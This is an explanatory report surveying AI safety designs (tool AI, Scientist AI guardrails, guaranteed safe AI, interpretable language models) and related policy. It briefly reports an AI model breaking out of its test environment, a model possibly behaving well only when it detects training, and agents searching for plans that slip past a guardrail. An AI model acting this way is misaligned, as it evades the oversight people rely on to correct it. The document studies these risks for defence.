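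Critics can also question what language agents are being compared with. A language agent looks safer than an opaque agent that learned everything by trial and error, but riskier than a chatbot that can only talk. Whether speeding up language agents reduces risk therefore depends on which of these systems people would otherwise have used.

### What developers had built by 2026

Karnofsky's expectation held for about a decade. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 answered questions and left users to act on the answers. Then the laboratories connected them to browsers, files and command lines. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build agents because users want them. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even if its engineers don't want that, and mentions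 that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The demand for agents is easy to confirm from what companies sell. Anecdotes are weaker evidence for the claim about drive, because a model that works around an obstacle may only be persisting with the task it was given.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives some evidence on what happens to the human reviewer. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This is roughly what Gwern predicted. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping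 in. These are a company's figures about its own product, and programmers can undo most mistakes more easily than a traveller can undo a flight booking.

Drexler's picture partly fits coding products, which often divide a job among agents, with one searching the files, another writing the code and another reviewing it. But the same general model usually fills several of these roles under different instructions, which weakens the review. If the writer lets through 10 per cent of serious errors and an independent reviewer misses 10 per cent of those, 1 per cent remain, whereas a reviewer that shares all of the writer's blind spots would catch none of them and leave the full 10 per cent.

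Supporters of language agents correctly predicted the form agents would take, but not how they would be trained. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason in 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method, in which its R1 model gained much of its skill from rewards for correct final answers. Developers thus kept the written reasoning steps but dropped the training condition that was supposed to make them an honest record of the model's reasoning.

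### The campaign for tool AI

If the market favours agents, supporters of tools need a way to counter it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes one in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, excels at that one task and does not act on its own initiative. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre wants to encourage AI of these kinds and stop companies from building systems that match or exceed people in all three.

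His category of tools is narrower than Karnofsky's, which included a superhuman adviser on every subject as long as it only advised. The narrower definition makes sense now that a short program can turn an adviser into an agent.

Aguirre proposes that governments cap the computing power used for any one model, at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. Like other limits on hardware, a cap by itself restricts tools and agents alike, and the same amount of computing produces more capable models each year as methods improve.

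He would also impose the heaviest legal liability on developers whose systems combine the three properties. This could weaken the economic argument for agents. Suppose that removing the reviewer saves a travel firm £2 a booking but causes one extra mistake in every thousand bookings, and each mistake costs somebody else £5,000. The mistakes then cost other people £5 a booking, so a firm that has to pay for them will keep the reviewer. Liability works less well against catastrophes, because no company could pay for one, and damages beyond what would bankrupt a company don't deter it any further.

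In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others, that welcomes AI tools and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement contrasts tools with something more dangerous, but the ban depends on a system's ability, so it wouldn't cover a moderately capable agent that can spend someone's money. Bengio has separately proposed a safer system, Scientist AI, which would make predictions without pursuing goals.

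The European Union's AI Act comes closer to protecting the reviewer's role. For high-risk uses, such as hiring, it requires providers to design systems that a person can override or stop, and to help that person stay alert to the temptation to rely too much on the output. An inspector can check that a firm employs such a person, but would find it much harder to check whether she still reads what she approves.

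## Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI

A person who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day will eventually stop reading them. Two proposed designs would automate the checking. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action causes harm, without having any aims of its own. Guaranteed safe AI would require a mathematical proof that a system stays within set limits before anyone uses it. Supporters are trying to advance both designs mainly by building and funding them.

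### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the industry's move towards general-purpose agents is dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. The system consists of a world model and an inference machine.

The world model generates theories about what caused the things people have observed, and gives each theory a weight. A theory gets more weight if it predicts the observations well and if it is short. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory 10 bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely.

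The inference machine answers questions with probabilities, ideally by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. Suppose a booking site has charged some customers twice. One theory, with a weight of 70 per cent, is that these customers clicked twice, so a customer who clicks once runs no risk. The other, with a weight of 30 per cent, is that the site repeats a charge when it is busy, which gives any customer a 10 per cent chance of paying twice. The average for a customer who clicks once is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10, or 3 per cent. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer zero. Bengio and colleagues say that ordinary training often produces such overconfidence, because a network scores just as well by relying on only one of several explanations that fit the data.

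Nobody can list every theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate the average. It could practise on imaginary cases generated from the world model. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo could generate as many practice games as it needed. Bengio and colleagues hope that the world, like Go, is easier to describe than to answer questions about. But AlphaGo was given the rules of Go, and they acknowledge that this approach has generally done less well when a system has to learn the rules itself.

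Scientist AI would also consider why people wrote something, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict text whether or not it is true. If a hotel's website describes its rooms as quiet, the world model would treat as fact only that somebody wrote this. The rooms might be quiet, or the owner might want to fill them, and the system would estimate the probability of each explanation.

### Why it might have no goals of its own

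Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. They want Scientist AI to be intelligent, to affect the world only through its answers, and to have no goals.

The argument that Scientist AI would have no goals depends on how its developers train it. They would reward it for matching the correct probability, given its data and its preference for short theories, whereas reinforcement learning rewards results. Each properly posed question has only one correct probability, so a system that skewed its answers to influence events would score worse. It would also have no memory of earlier questions, and so nowhere to keep a long-term plan.

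If this works, more computing power should make the system safer by bringing its answers closer to the correct ones. By contrast, more computing power can also make an agent better at finding loopholes in its instructions. But the mathematical guarantee applies only to perfect training, and in practice the network might never come across the right theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and suggest starting from theories that human scientists have already proposed.

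### What a threshold demands of a guardrail

Scientist AI could help researchers choose which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories. It could also work as a guardrail for another AI system. When that system proposes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would break any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. Concierge could still try to tick the residents' discount box, but a guardrail that checks for false declarations should stop it.

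The threshold has to be very low because small risks accumulate over many actions. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 per cent and an agent takes 10,000 independent actions, each with exactly that chance of causing harm. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Chance of harm per action | Chance of at least one harm in 10,000 actions | In 1 million actions |
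|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% |

Most real actions would probably be well below the threshold, so the total risk would be smaller. An operator could also control the overall risk more directly by adding up the estimates and stopping the agent once the sum reached an agreed limit. Both methods need the guardrail's probabilities to be well calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 1 in 10,000 happen about that often.

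It is hard to check whether a guardrail accurately estimates the probability of rare harms. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain can find out within a year or two whether it rains on about a tenth of those days. To be 95 per cent confident that a rate of harm is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent actions with no harm. For 1 in a million, it takes about 3 million. A travel company could collect that much evidence about wrongly charged cards, but nobody can collect it about catastrophes. People would have to assume that a guardrail's accuracy about small harms carries over to enormous ones.

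A guardrail that is well calibrated on average can still fail if the agent searches for actions that get through. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly passes 1 in 1,000 harmful plans. It will almost certainly stop an agent that proposes one harmful plan, but if the agent tries 1,000 versions and the guardrail's mistakes are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain, and extra time for the guardrail to reason about suspicious cases. They also say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because the most capable agents come from companies with far more computing power than any non-profit.

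### Proving that a water tank stays within its limits

A proof avoids the need to wait for millions of harmless actions. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems above some level of risk should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, and that their developers should have to provide the evidence. The lead author is the software engineer David Dalrymple, and Bengio is one of the others. Their approach has three parts:

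- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a means of checking a proof that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

In an invented example, a neural network controls the pump for a town's water tank and tries to run it when electricity is cheap. In the world model, the pump can raise the water level by up to 20 centimetres a minute, and the town's use lowers it by up to 10. The specification requires the level to stay between 1 and 9 metres.

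Engineers add a simple monitor with a backup controller. If the level is above 8.8 metres, the backup turns the pump off. If it is below 1.1 metres, the backup runs the pump at full power. Otherwise the neural network decides. The proof covers three cases:

1. Between 1.1 and 8.8 metres, the level can fall by at most 10 centimetres or rise by at most 20 in the next minute, so it stays between 1 and 9 metres whatever the network does.
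2. Above 8.8 metres, the pump is off, so the level can't rise.
3. Below 1.1 metres, the pump adds 20 centimetres a minute and the town uses at most 10, so the level rises.

So if the level starts within the limits, it will still be within them a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network, and it would hold even if the network's goal were to flood the town.

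Proofs about real systems are much longer, but a proof can be easy to check even when it is hard to find, like the solution to a sudoku. People can therefore let an untrusted AI system write the proof, provided they trust the small program that checks it.

However, the proof's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a water main bursts and the level falls by 50 centimetres a minute, the tank can run dry even if the proof contains no errors. Engineers can account for such events with probabilities. Suppose records show that the town's water use exceeds the assumed maximum in one minute out of every million. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so if the minutes are independent, the proof guarantees only that the chance of breaking the limits within a year is below about 41 per cent. A stronger guarantee would require a larger safety margin or a bigger pump.

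### What LawZero and ARIA have built and changed

In 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million in donations to develop Scientist AI. LawZero has since published a non-technical overview of the design and research on related problems. One paper discusses whether a model could tell that it is in training from the kind of random noise that engineers add to its calculations. If it can, it might behave well only during training.

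In July 2026 LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). This suggests that the complete system didn't yet exist. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the main training methods only on narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than those of the leading laboratories.

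Guaranteed safe AI has a larger public funder. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government's agency for funding high-risk research, has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed, with £59m. It started in 2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to create mathematical languages and software for writing models and proofs, pay a non-profit £18m to develop the necessary machine learning, and test the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The hope was that successful demonstrations would help build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

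ARIA has since dropped much of this plan, cancelling the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that leading models had improved faster than he expected, so the abilities he had planned to fund would probably soon arrive anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants. The £18m went to the software tools instead.

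ARIA then cancelled the second round of applications to physical systems and moved that work to cybersecurity. It had wanted to use these applications to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, this relied on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme should concentrate on making society more resilient.

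| | Done by late 2026 | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Published the design and related research, and obtained computing from Nvidia | Training and testing the main components at scale, then a complete Scientist AI |
| ARIA | Funded more than 20 theory projects, supported mathematical models of drug supply chains, and committed £22m to eight cybersecurity projects | A finished open-source toolkit, and proofs for widely used software and hardware |

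Some of this work is at an early stage. The drug supply team, for example, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled their supply chains and identified the most promising uses for AI, and is now working with companies to build and test products. Another team, at the University of Oxford (2025), set out to provide guarantees for AI that helps run business processes.

The best evidence that verification works predates the programme and doesn't involve AI. In a project run by DARPA, the American military research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that could carry a crew. But writing the proofs took a lot of work, and much more for larger programs. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work. One of its new cybersecurity projects concerns code used on millions of Android devices. The programming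 language Rust has already removed many memory bugs there, but it can't show that a program does what its designers intended.

In the terms of differential technology development, ARIA first tried to create a substitute for the usual way of deploying AI, and now mostly funds defensive technology. That could be the better use of the money, but it means the current programme wouldn't show that people can steer AI towards a safer design, even if it succeeded completely.

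### How a predictor could start to act like an agent

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose it publishes a 5 per cent chance that a bank will fail this month. Depositors stay calm, and the forecast proves accurate. If it had published 90 per cent, they might have withdrawn their money and made that forecast accurate too. When more than one answer would prove accurate, a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives.

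Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking for the probability in an imaginary world where nobody sees the answer. That question has only one correct answer. A second copy of the system could then estimate whether publishing the answer would cause harm. The drawback is that the forecast describes a world slightly different from the real one, since real depositors will read it. The imaginary world also has to be possible, because a question with an impossible premise has no correct probability. The system could give any number without making a mistake, so the guardrail should reject such questions.

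A theory might also contain a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that describing a goal takes extra bits, which make the theory less likely, and that planning uses computing power the system needs for accurate predictions. This is more reassuring about the ideal system than about the real one. A good theory of human affairs has to describe people with goals anyway, so a hidden goal may add few bits. And the penalty for extra bits applies to the theories, whereas the answers come from a neural network whose calculations may be as hard to interpret as any other network's. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

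Their short-term plan makes the problem worse. A full Scientist AI will take a long time to build, so they suggest first further training an existing language model to act as a guardrail. This guardrail could be about as capable as the agents it checks, but it would start from a model that has learned to imitate people, possibly including their goals. So the argument that the system has no goals is weakest for the version people could use soonest.

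Finally, as with Karnofsky's tools, someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent on purpose by writing a short program that carries out its suggestions. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone can't prevent this, and call for security and laws as well.

### When nobody can write down what counts as harm

Even the water tank's one-sentence specification is incomplete. A neural network could satisfy it while switching the pump on and off so often that the motor burns out. The engineers could add a rule about the motor, but nobody could list every way an AI running a company might hurt somebody.

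Scientist AI considers many interpretations of a rule at once. If the rule is "don't deceive anyone", the guardrail can block any action that probably breaks a plausible reading, whether strict or loose. This protects against loopholes but may block too much. Suppose there are 20 plausible readings, and each one independently rules out 5 per cent of harmless actions by mistake. A guardrail that enforced them all would block about 64 per cent of harmless actions. The readings would overlap in practice, so the real figure would be lower, but users will want to loosen or turn off a guardrail that keeps stopping ordinary work.

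Better interpretation won't resolve disagreements about values, such as how much risk of a power cut to accept in exchange for cheaper electricity. ARIA has funded social scientists to study how the people affected could decide such questions together. Deciding them together seems manageable for a power grid, which already has regulators and published standards, but it would be far harder for an AI that does almost any job for almost anyone.

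World models run into similar trouble. An engineer can measure how fast a pump fills a tank, but nobody can prove how a million people will react to an email. *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from researchers in China, argues that both guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI often fall short in open-ended settings, where people can't foresee every new risk. It proposes systems that keep learning from simulated attacks and real incidents, much as an immune system does, and that form safe goals of their own. But learning from real incidents works only if people survive the first one, and letting systems form their own goals would bring back what Bengio is trying to remove.

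Supporters of verification reply, more modestly, that a model can give ranges instead of exact probabilities where the evidence is poor, and that a monitor can raise an alarm when observations stop matching the model. For the tank, the system can then fall back on a simple controller. It's less clear what the equivalent would be for an agent halfway through negotiating a merger. For scientific models of things like epidemics and the economy, Ammann plans to verify consistency instead of correctness, though a model that doesn't contradict itself can still be wrong about the epidemic or economy it describes.

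The objection therefore seems to rule out proving that a general-purpose agent is safe in society at large, at least with any foreseeable method. It is much weaker against using proofs for pumps, chips and cryptography, where people can state what they want and test most of the assumptions.

### Whether anyone would adopt a slower design

No frontier developer has announced that it uses Scientist AI or the complete guaranteed safe approach. Developers do use some related methods. Several screen their models' outputs with automatic filters, and Google DeepMind and DeepSeek have trained models to write proofs that a computer can check. But a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons doesn't estimate the harm from every action, and a model that writes proofs can still run inside an ordinary agent.

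Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools applies to Scientist AI if companies have to use it instead of an agent. As a guardrail, it would be a safety technology instead of a substitute, and easier to adopt because a company could keep its agent. There would still be a safety tax, because running a second system as capable as the first could roughly double the company's computing costs, and the guardrail would block or delay some harmless actions.

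The cost of proofs could fall much faster than the cost of guardrails, because AI is getting better at writing proofs. A company might also want proofs for its own reasons, such as having fewer security holes. The Rust campaign benefited from a similar overlap between safety and convenience. In each case, though, a successful product would make particular programs safer without changing the design of the most capable models.

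Dalrymple hopes that the laboratories will use ARIA's toolkit. He expects them to train new models on the toolkit's problems, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of test cases, and those models would be better at using the toolkit. This could help defenders, but it is also capability spillover, because a model that learns to write provably correct software becomes a better programmer, and its developer can use that model in any agent.

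## Language models built to be interpretable

The proof about the water tank holds even if nobody knows what the neural network running the pump is doing. For systems too general for such proofs, people would like to look inside the network to see why it chose one action over another. Researchers can study a finished network and try to work out what its parts do, or train a different kind whose parts are easier to understand. The second kind of network is a substitute, a safer technology that replaces a riskier one, so its prospects depend on its safety tax. Published figures for two such designs give a rough idea of that tax.

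### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for building understandable models, though she was writing about much simpler systems than language models. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), Rudin objected to the common practice of using a second model to explain a black box. The explanation can't match the black box perfectly, because then people could use the explanation alone. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong.

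An explanation can also match the results and still give the wrong reason. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS calculated them from age and criminal history instead.

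She preferred models that people can read in full. One of her examples predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of three rules applies:

- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, a model that uses three factors was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130. Its forms are also less likely to contain clerical errors. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

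Many researchers assumed that an interpretable model must be less accurate. Rudin called this a myth, at least for data that come as a table with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of competing methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more by seeing what a model was doing, which exposed errors in the data. The safety tax in such cases may be zero or even negative, but a company can charge for a proprietary model like COMPAS more easily than for three short rules. Rudin therefore suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform.

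Neither proposal has become a general rule in the United States or the European Union. Rudin pointed out that European data protection law required only an explanation, which might not have to be accurate. The EU's later AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but doesn't require an interpretable model. She conceded that the evidence about COMPAS had not slowed the American justice system's move towards proprietary models. Her work has had a clearer influence on research, including on one of the language models described below. But her point about accuracy doesn't carry over directly to language, because text isn't organised into variables such as age and prior offences, and nobody has found a short set of rules that can generate it.

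### Why finished networks are hard to read

In an ordinary neural network, each neuron (a unit that computes one of the network's internal numbers) connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to have several unrelated functions. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

Researchers have tools for untangling this. A probe is a small model that learns to read a particular fact from the internal numbers. It might reveal that Concierge's network contains the information that its user lives in Leeds, but not whether the network uses that information when it ticks the residents' discount box. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the internal numbers into a longer list of simpler features, many of which people can recognise. However, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable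 Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders that start from different random numbers find different features. The paper also cites a study in which random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some tests. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which builds models designed to be interpretable and so has an interest in stressing these weaknesses, but researchers elsewhere have documented them too.

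### Networks with most of the connections removed

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of a network affects another, and a weight of zero means there is no connection. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. They started with all the connections and gradually reduced the number, keeping the largest weights in each part of the network after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was not zero. A neuron with so few connections is less able to do several jobs at once.

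The models learned only to write Python code. The researchers devised 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. They usually required an error equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

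One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit works like this:

1. Near the start of the network, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
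3. The same layer copies the second neuron's value from there to the current position.
4. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. It still works with the rest of the network frozen, and the model fails at the task without the circuit. Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

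Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues show this trade-off as a curve rather than a single figure. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both the predictions and the circuits. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary model cost £1m to train, its sparse equivalent would cost between £100m and £1bn.

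Sparse networks run slowly partly because of the hardware lottery that Hooker described. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way and only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. The scattered non-zero weights of a sparse network don't fit into these blocks. Even a chip designed for sparse networks wouldn't remove the problem, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which would leave less room for calculation.

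### Routing predictions through named concepts

A cheaper approach is to leave most of the network unchanged and make only its last stage readable. In February 2026, Guide Labs released a model with 8 billion weights that does this (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). It was the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable as of August 2026, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

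The idea comes from concept bottleneck models, which researchers first used for tasks such as identifying birds. Such a model estimates named features, such as wing colour, and then predicts the species from those features alone. To do the same for language, Guide Labs needed a list of concepts and a vast amount of text labelled with them. Its software split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, and a language model tagged each passage. Merging similar tags produced over 33,000 concepts, from broad themes to narrow technical topics. A smaller model then labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

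For each token, Steerling's main network produces a list of numbers, *h*. The added stage splits *h* into three lists:

- ***k*, the named concepts.** Each concept has its own list of numbers. The model estimates how strongly each concept is present, multiplies its list by that estimate and adds up the results.
- ***u*, the unnamed concepts.** The model calculates this part in the same way, using a larger set of concepts that it forms for itself during training.
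- ***e*, the residual.** This is whatever remains, or *h* − *k* − *u*.

Every possible next token *y* also has a list of numbers, *W*, and the model scores the token by multiplying matching entries and adding them up:

score of *y* = *k* · *W* + *u* · *W* + *e* · *W*

Because the score is a sum, software can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed. Suppose Clerk used such a model, and the word "resident" scored 7 points: 3 from a concept called "discount fares", 2 from "regional government", 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Removing "regional government" at this stage would lower the score to 5. If the other words' scores stayed the same, the odds of the model choosing "resident" would fall by a factor of about 7.4. An operator can similarly use the concepts' lists to steer the model towards or away from a topic without retraining it.

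The weak point is the residual. The three parts always add up to *h*, so splitting it doesn't by itself limit what information passes through. A model could send everything through the residual and not use the named concepts at all. Guide Labs discourages this during training by randomly dropping parts of the residual and penalising the model when its concepts leave a lot unexplained.

### The safety tax in practice

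Steerling scored within about 10 per cent of the average of other open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. If the other models averaged 60 points on a set of tests, Steerling would get about 54. These are the company's own results, and they also reflect factors other than Steerling's interpretable design. A model trained with much less computing power should do somewhat worse, and Steerling, unlike most language models, is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens a block at a time.

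Madsen and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing the same small models with and without the concepts over a thousandfold range of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced prediction error by about 13 per cent in ordinary models and about 15 per cent in the same models with concepts. For diffusion models, the figures were about 11 and 15 per cent. So the loss in performance from adding concepts didn't grow with scale over the range they tested.

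Madsen and colleagues attribute the steepness of these trends to the list of concepts, which holds back the smallest models. The list stays the same length however small the model is, so it takes up about 89 per cent of all the weights in a model with a main network of 10 million weights. The share is about 4 per cent in Steerling and would be below 1 per cent in a frontier model, because doubling the width of a network doubles the size of the concept stage but quadruples the size of each layer. Taken literally, the trends would mean that the interpretable versions eventually overtake the ordinary ones, but this explanation makes that less certain.

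This projection assumes that 33,000 concepts are enough. A more capable model may need concepts that aren't on the list, and Guide Labs would then have to lengthen the list or let the model rely more on the unnamed part. The forecasts have also been slightly optimistic. Steerling gave the correct tokens roughly 10 per cent less probability than the best-fitting trend from the small models had predicted.

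| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What people can read | Every step of some simple tasks | How much each concept adds to a token's score |
| Size reached | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 8 billion weights |
| Measured cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for similar ability | Scores within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times the computing power |
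| Likely change with scale | Wider models improve, but sparse calculations remain inefficient | Concept stage shrinks from 4% of the weights to under 1% |

The two designs differ so much in cost mainly because they offer different kinds of interpretability. OpenAI's method changes every calculation in the network, while Guide Labs' method changes only the last one. A laboratory might accept Steerling's extra cost if customers or regulators wanted the explanations, but no commercial developer would pay a hundred times as much to run a model of the same ability.

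### Whether readable parts make an understandable model

A concept's label may not describe all the information the concept contains. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" might also contain information about somebody's gender. The software would still calculate the concept's contribution correctly, but a person reading the label would misunderstand that contribution. This problem, called concept leakage, matters for safety because a model could act on information that no label mentions. To reduce it, Guide Labs often replaces the model's estimates with the correct labels during training, especially at the beginning.

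The company also tested whether the names make sense to people. Nine annotators saw the words most closely associated with each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of cases and noise in 17 per cent, with the rest borderline. In a second round of 34 concepts, people rated the company's automatic names at 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people at 3.50. The names therefore seem to describe the labelled text reasonably well, but this is weaker evidence about leakage, which depends on what the trained model does with each concept.

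A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any real effect on its decisions. This seems wrong for the last stage, because the concepts' contributions are part of the score. The objection is stronger for the earlier layers, where the network could form a plan while the concepts showed only which topics were behind its next few words. Clerk's user could learn that "discount fares" raised the score of "resident" and still not know whether the model had represented her as ineligible. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

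The unnamed concepts are another gap. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the company had never taught the model, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. The company had to find them by examining the finished model, the kind of work that interpretable designs are supposed to make unnecessary.

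Sparse models have the opposite problem. People can follow each circuit in detail, but there are far too many of them. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they studied closely. At that rate, 10,000 behaviours would take one person about 40 years. The other two circuits were also messier than the one for quotation marks. The parts that track how deeply a list is nested have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that they left out of their description have another 1,217. AI could do much of this work, but Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

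It's also doubtful whether either method will reach the most capable models. Gao and colleagues say sparse models probably never will. Guide Labs' method has no such obvious barrier, but training Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/13,000 of the limit Aguirre proposed for a single model. Nobody has published a test of whether Steerling's concepts would keep their meanings in a model near that limit.

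### Using a small model to study a larger one

An interpretable model can be useful even if nobody sells it. Gao and colleagues studied the nested-list circuit and noticed that the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had traced. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model can share a weakness, though all the models were small.

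OpenAI's researchers also tried to link a sparse model more directly to an ordinary one. They trained the two together, adding "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and sent the change across the bridge. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on punctuation at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. Both tests used networks with four layers.

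Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly used sparse models as research equipment. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. It uses sparse models to develop tools that might later work on ordinary ones. Such tools would be valuable, but they wouldn't make sparse models cheaper to run.

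Used this way, an interpretable model becomes part of a safety technology for the existing design rather than a substitute for it. Its high running cost then matters much less, because a laboratory needs only one copy for research and can keep selling its ordinary model. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the cost further by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow and important behaviour, such as deception. They haven't shown that this works, and deception is much harder to define than a missing quotation mark. OpenAI calls the research a very ambitious bet in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The company considers reading a model's chain of thought more useful for now, but warns that this may stop working.

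## How readable and latent reasoning differ, and what has been measured

Tracing a circuit through a network can take a researcher a whole day. Reading what a model writes before it acts is much quicker and works on the largest models, but it helps only if the text contains the reasoning behind the action. Even in Clerk, which writes out its reasoning, a more capable model might not need to write as much, or might write something unrelated to how it made its choice. Researchers had measured both effects by late 2026.

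### Why a model writes out its working

A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, and a step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on each other in one pass. After the last layer, an ordinary transformer can return a result to the first layer only by writing it as a token.

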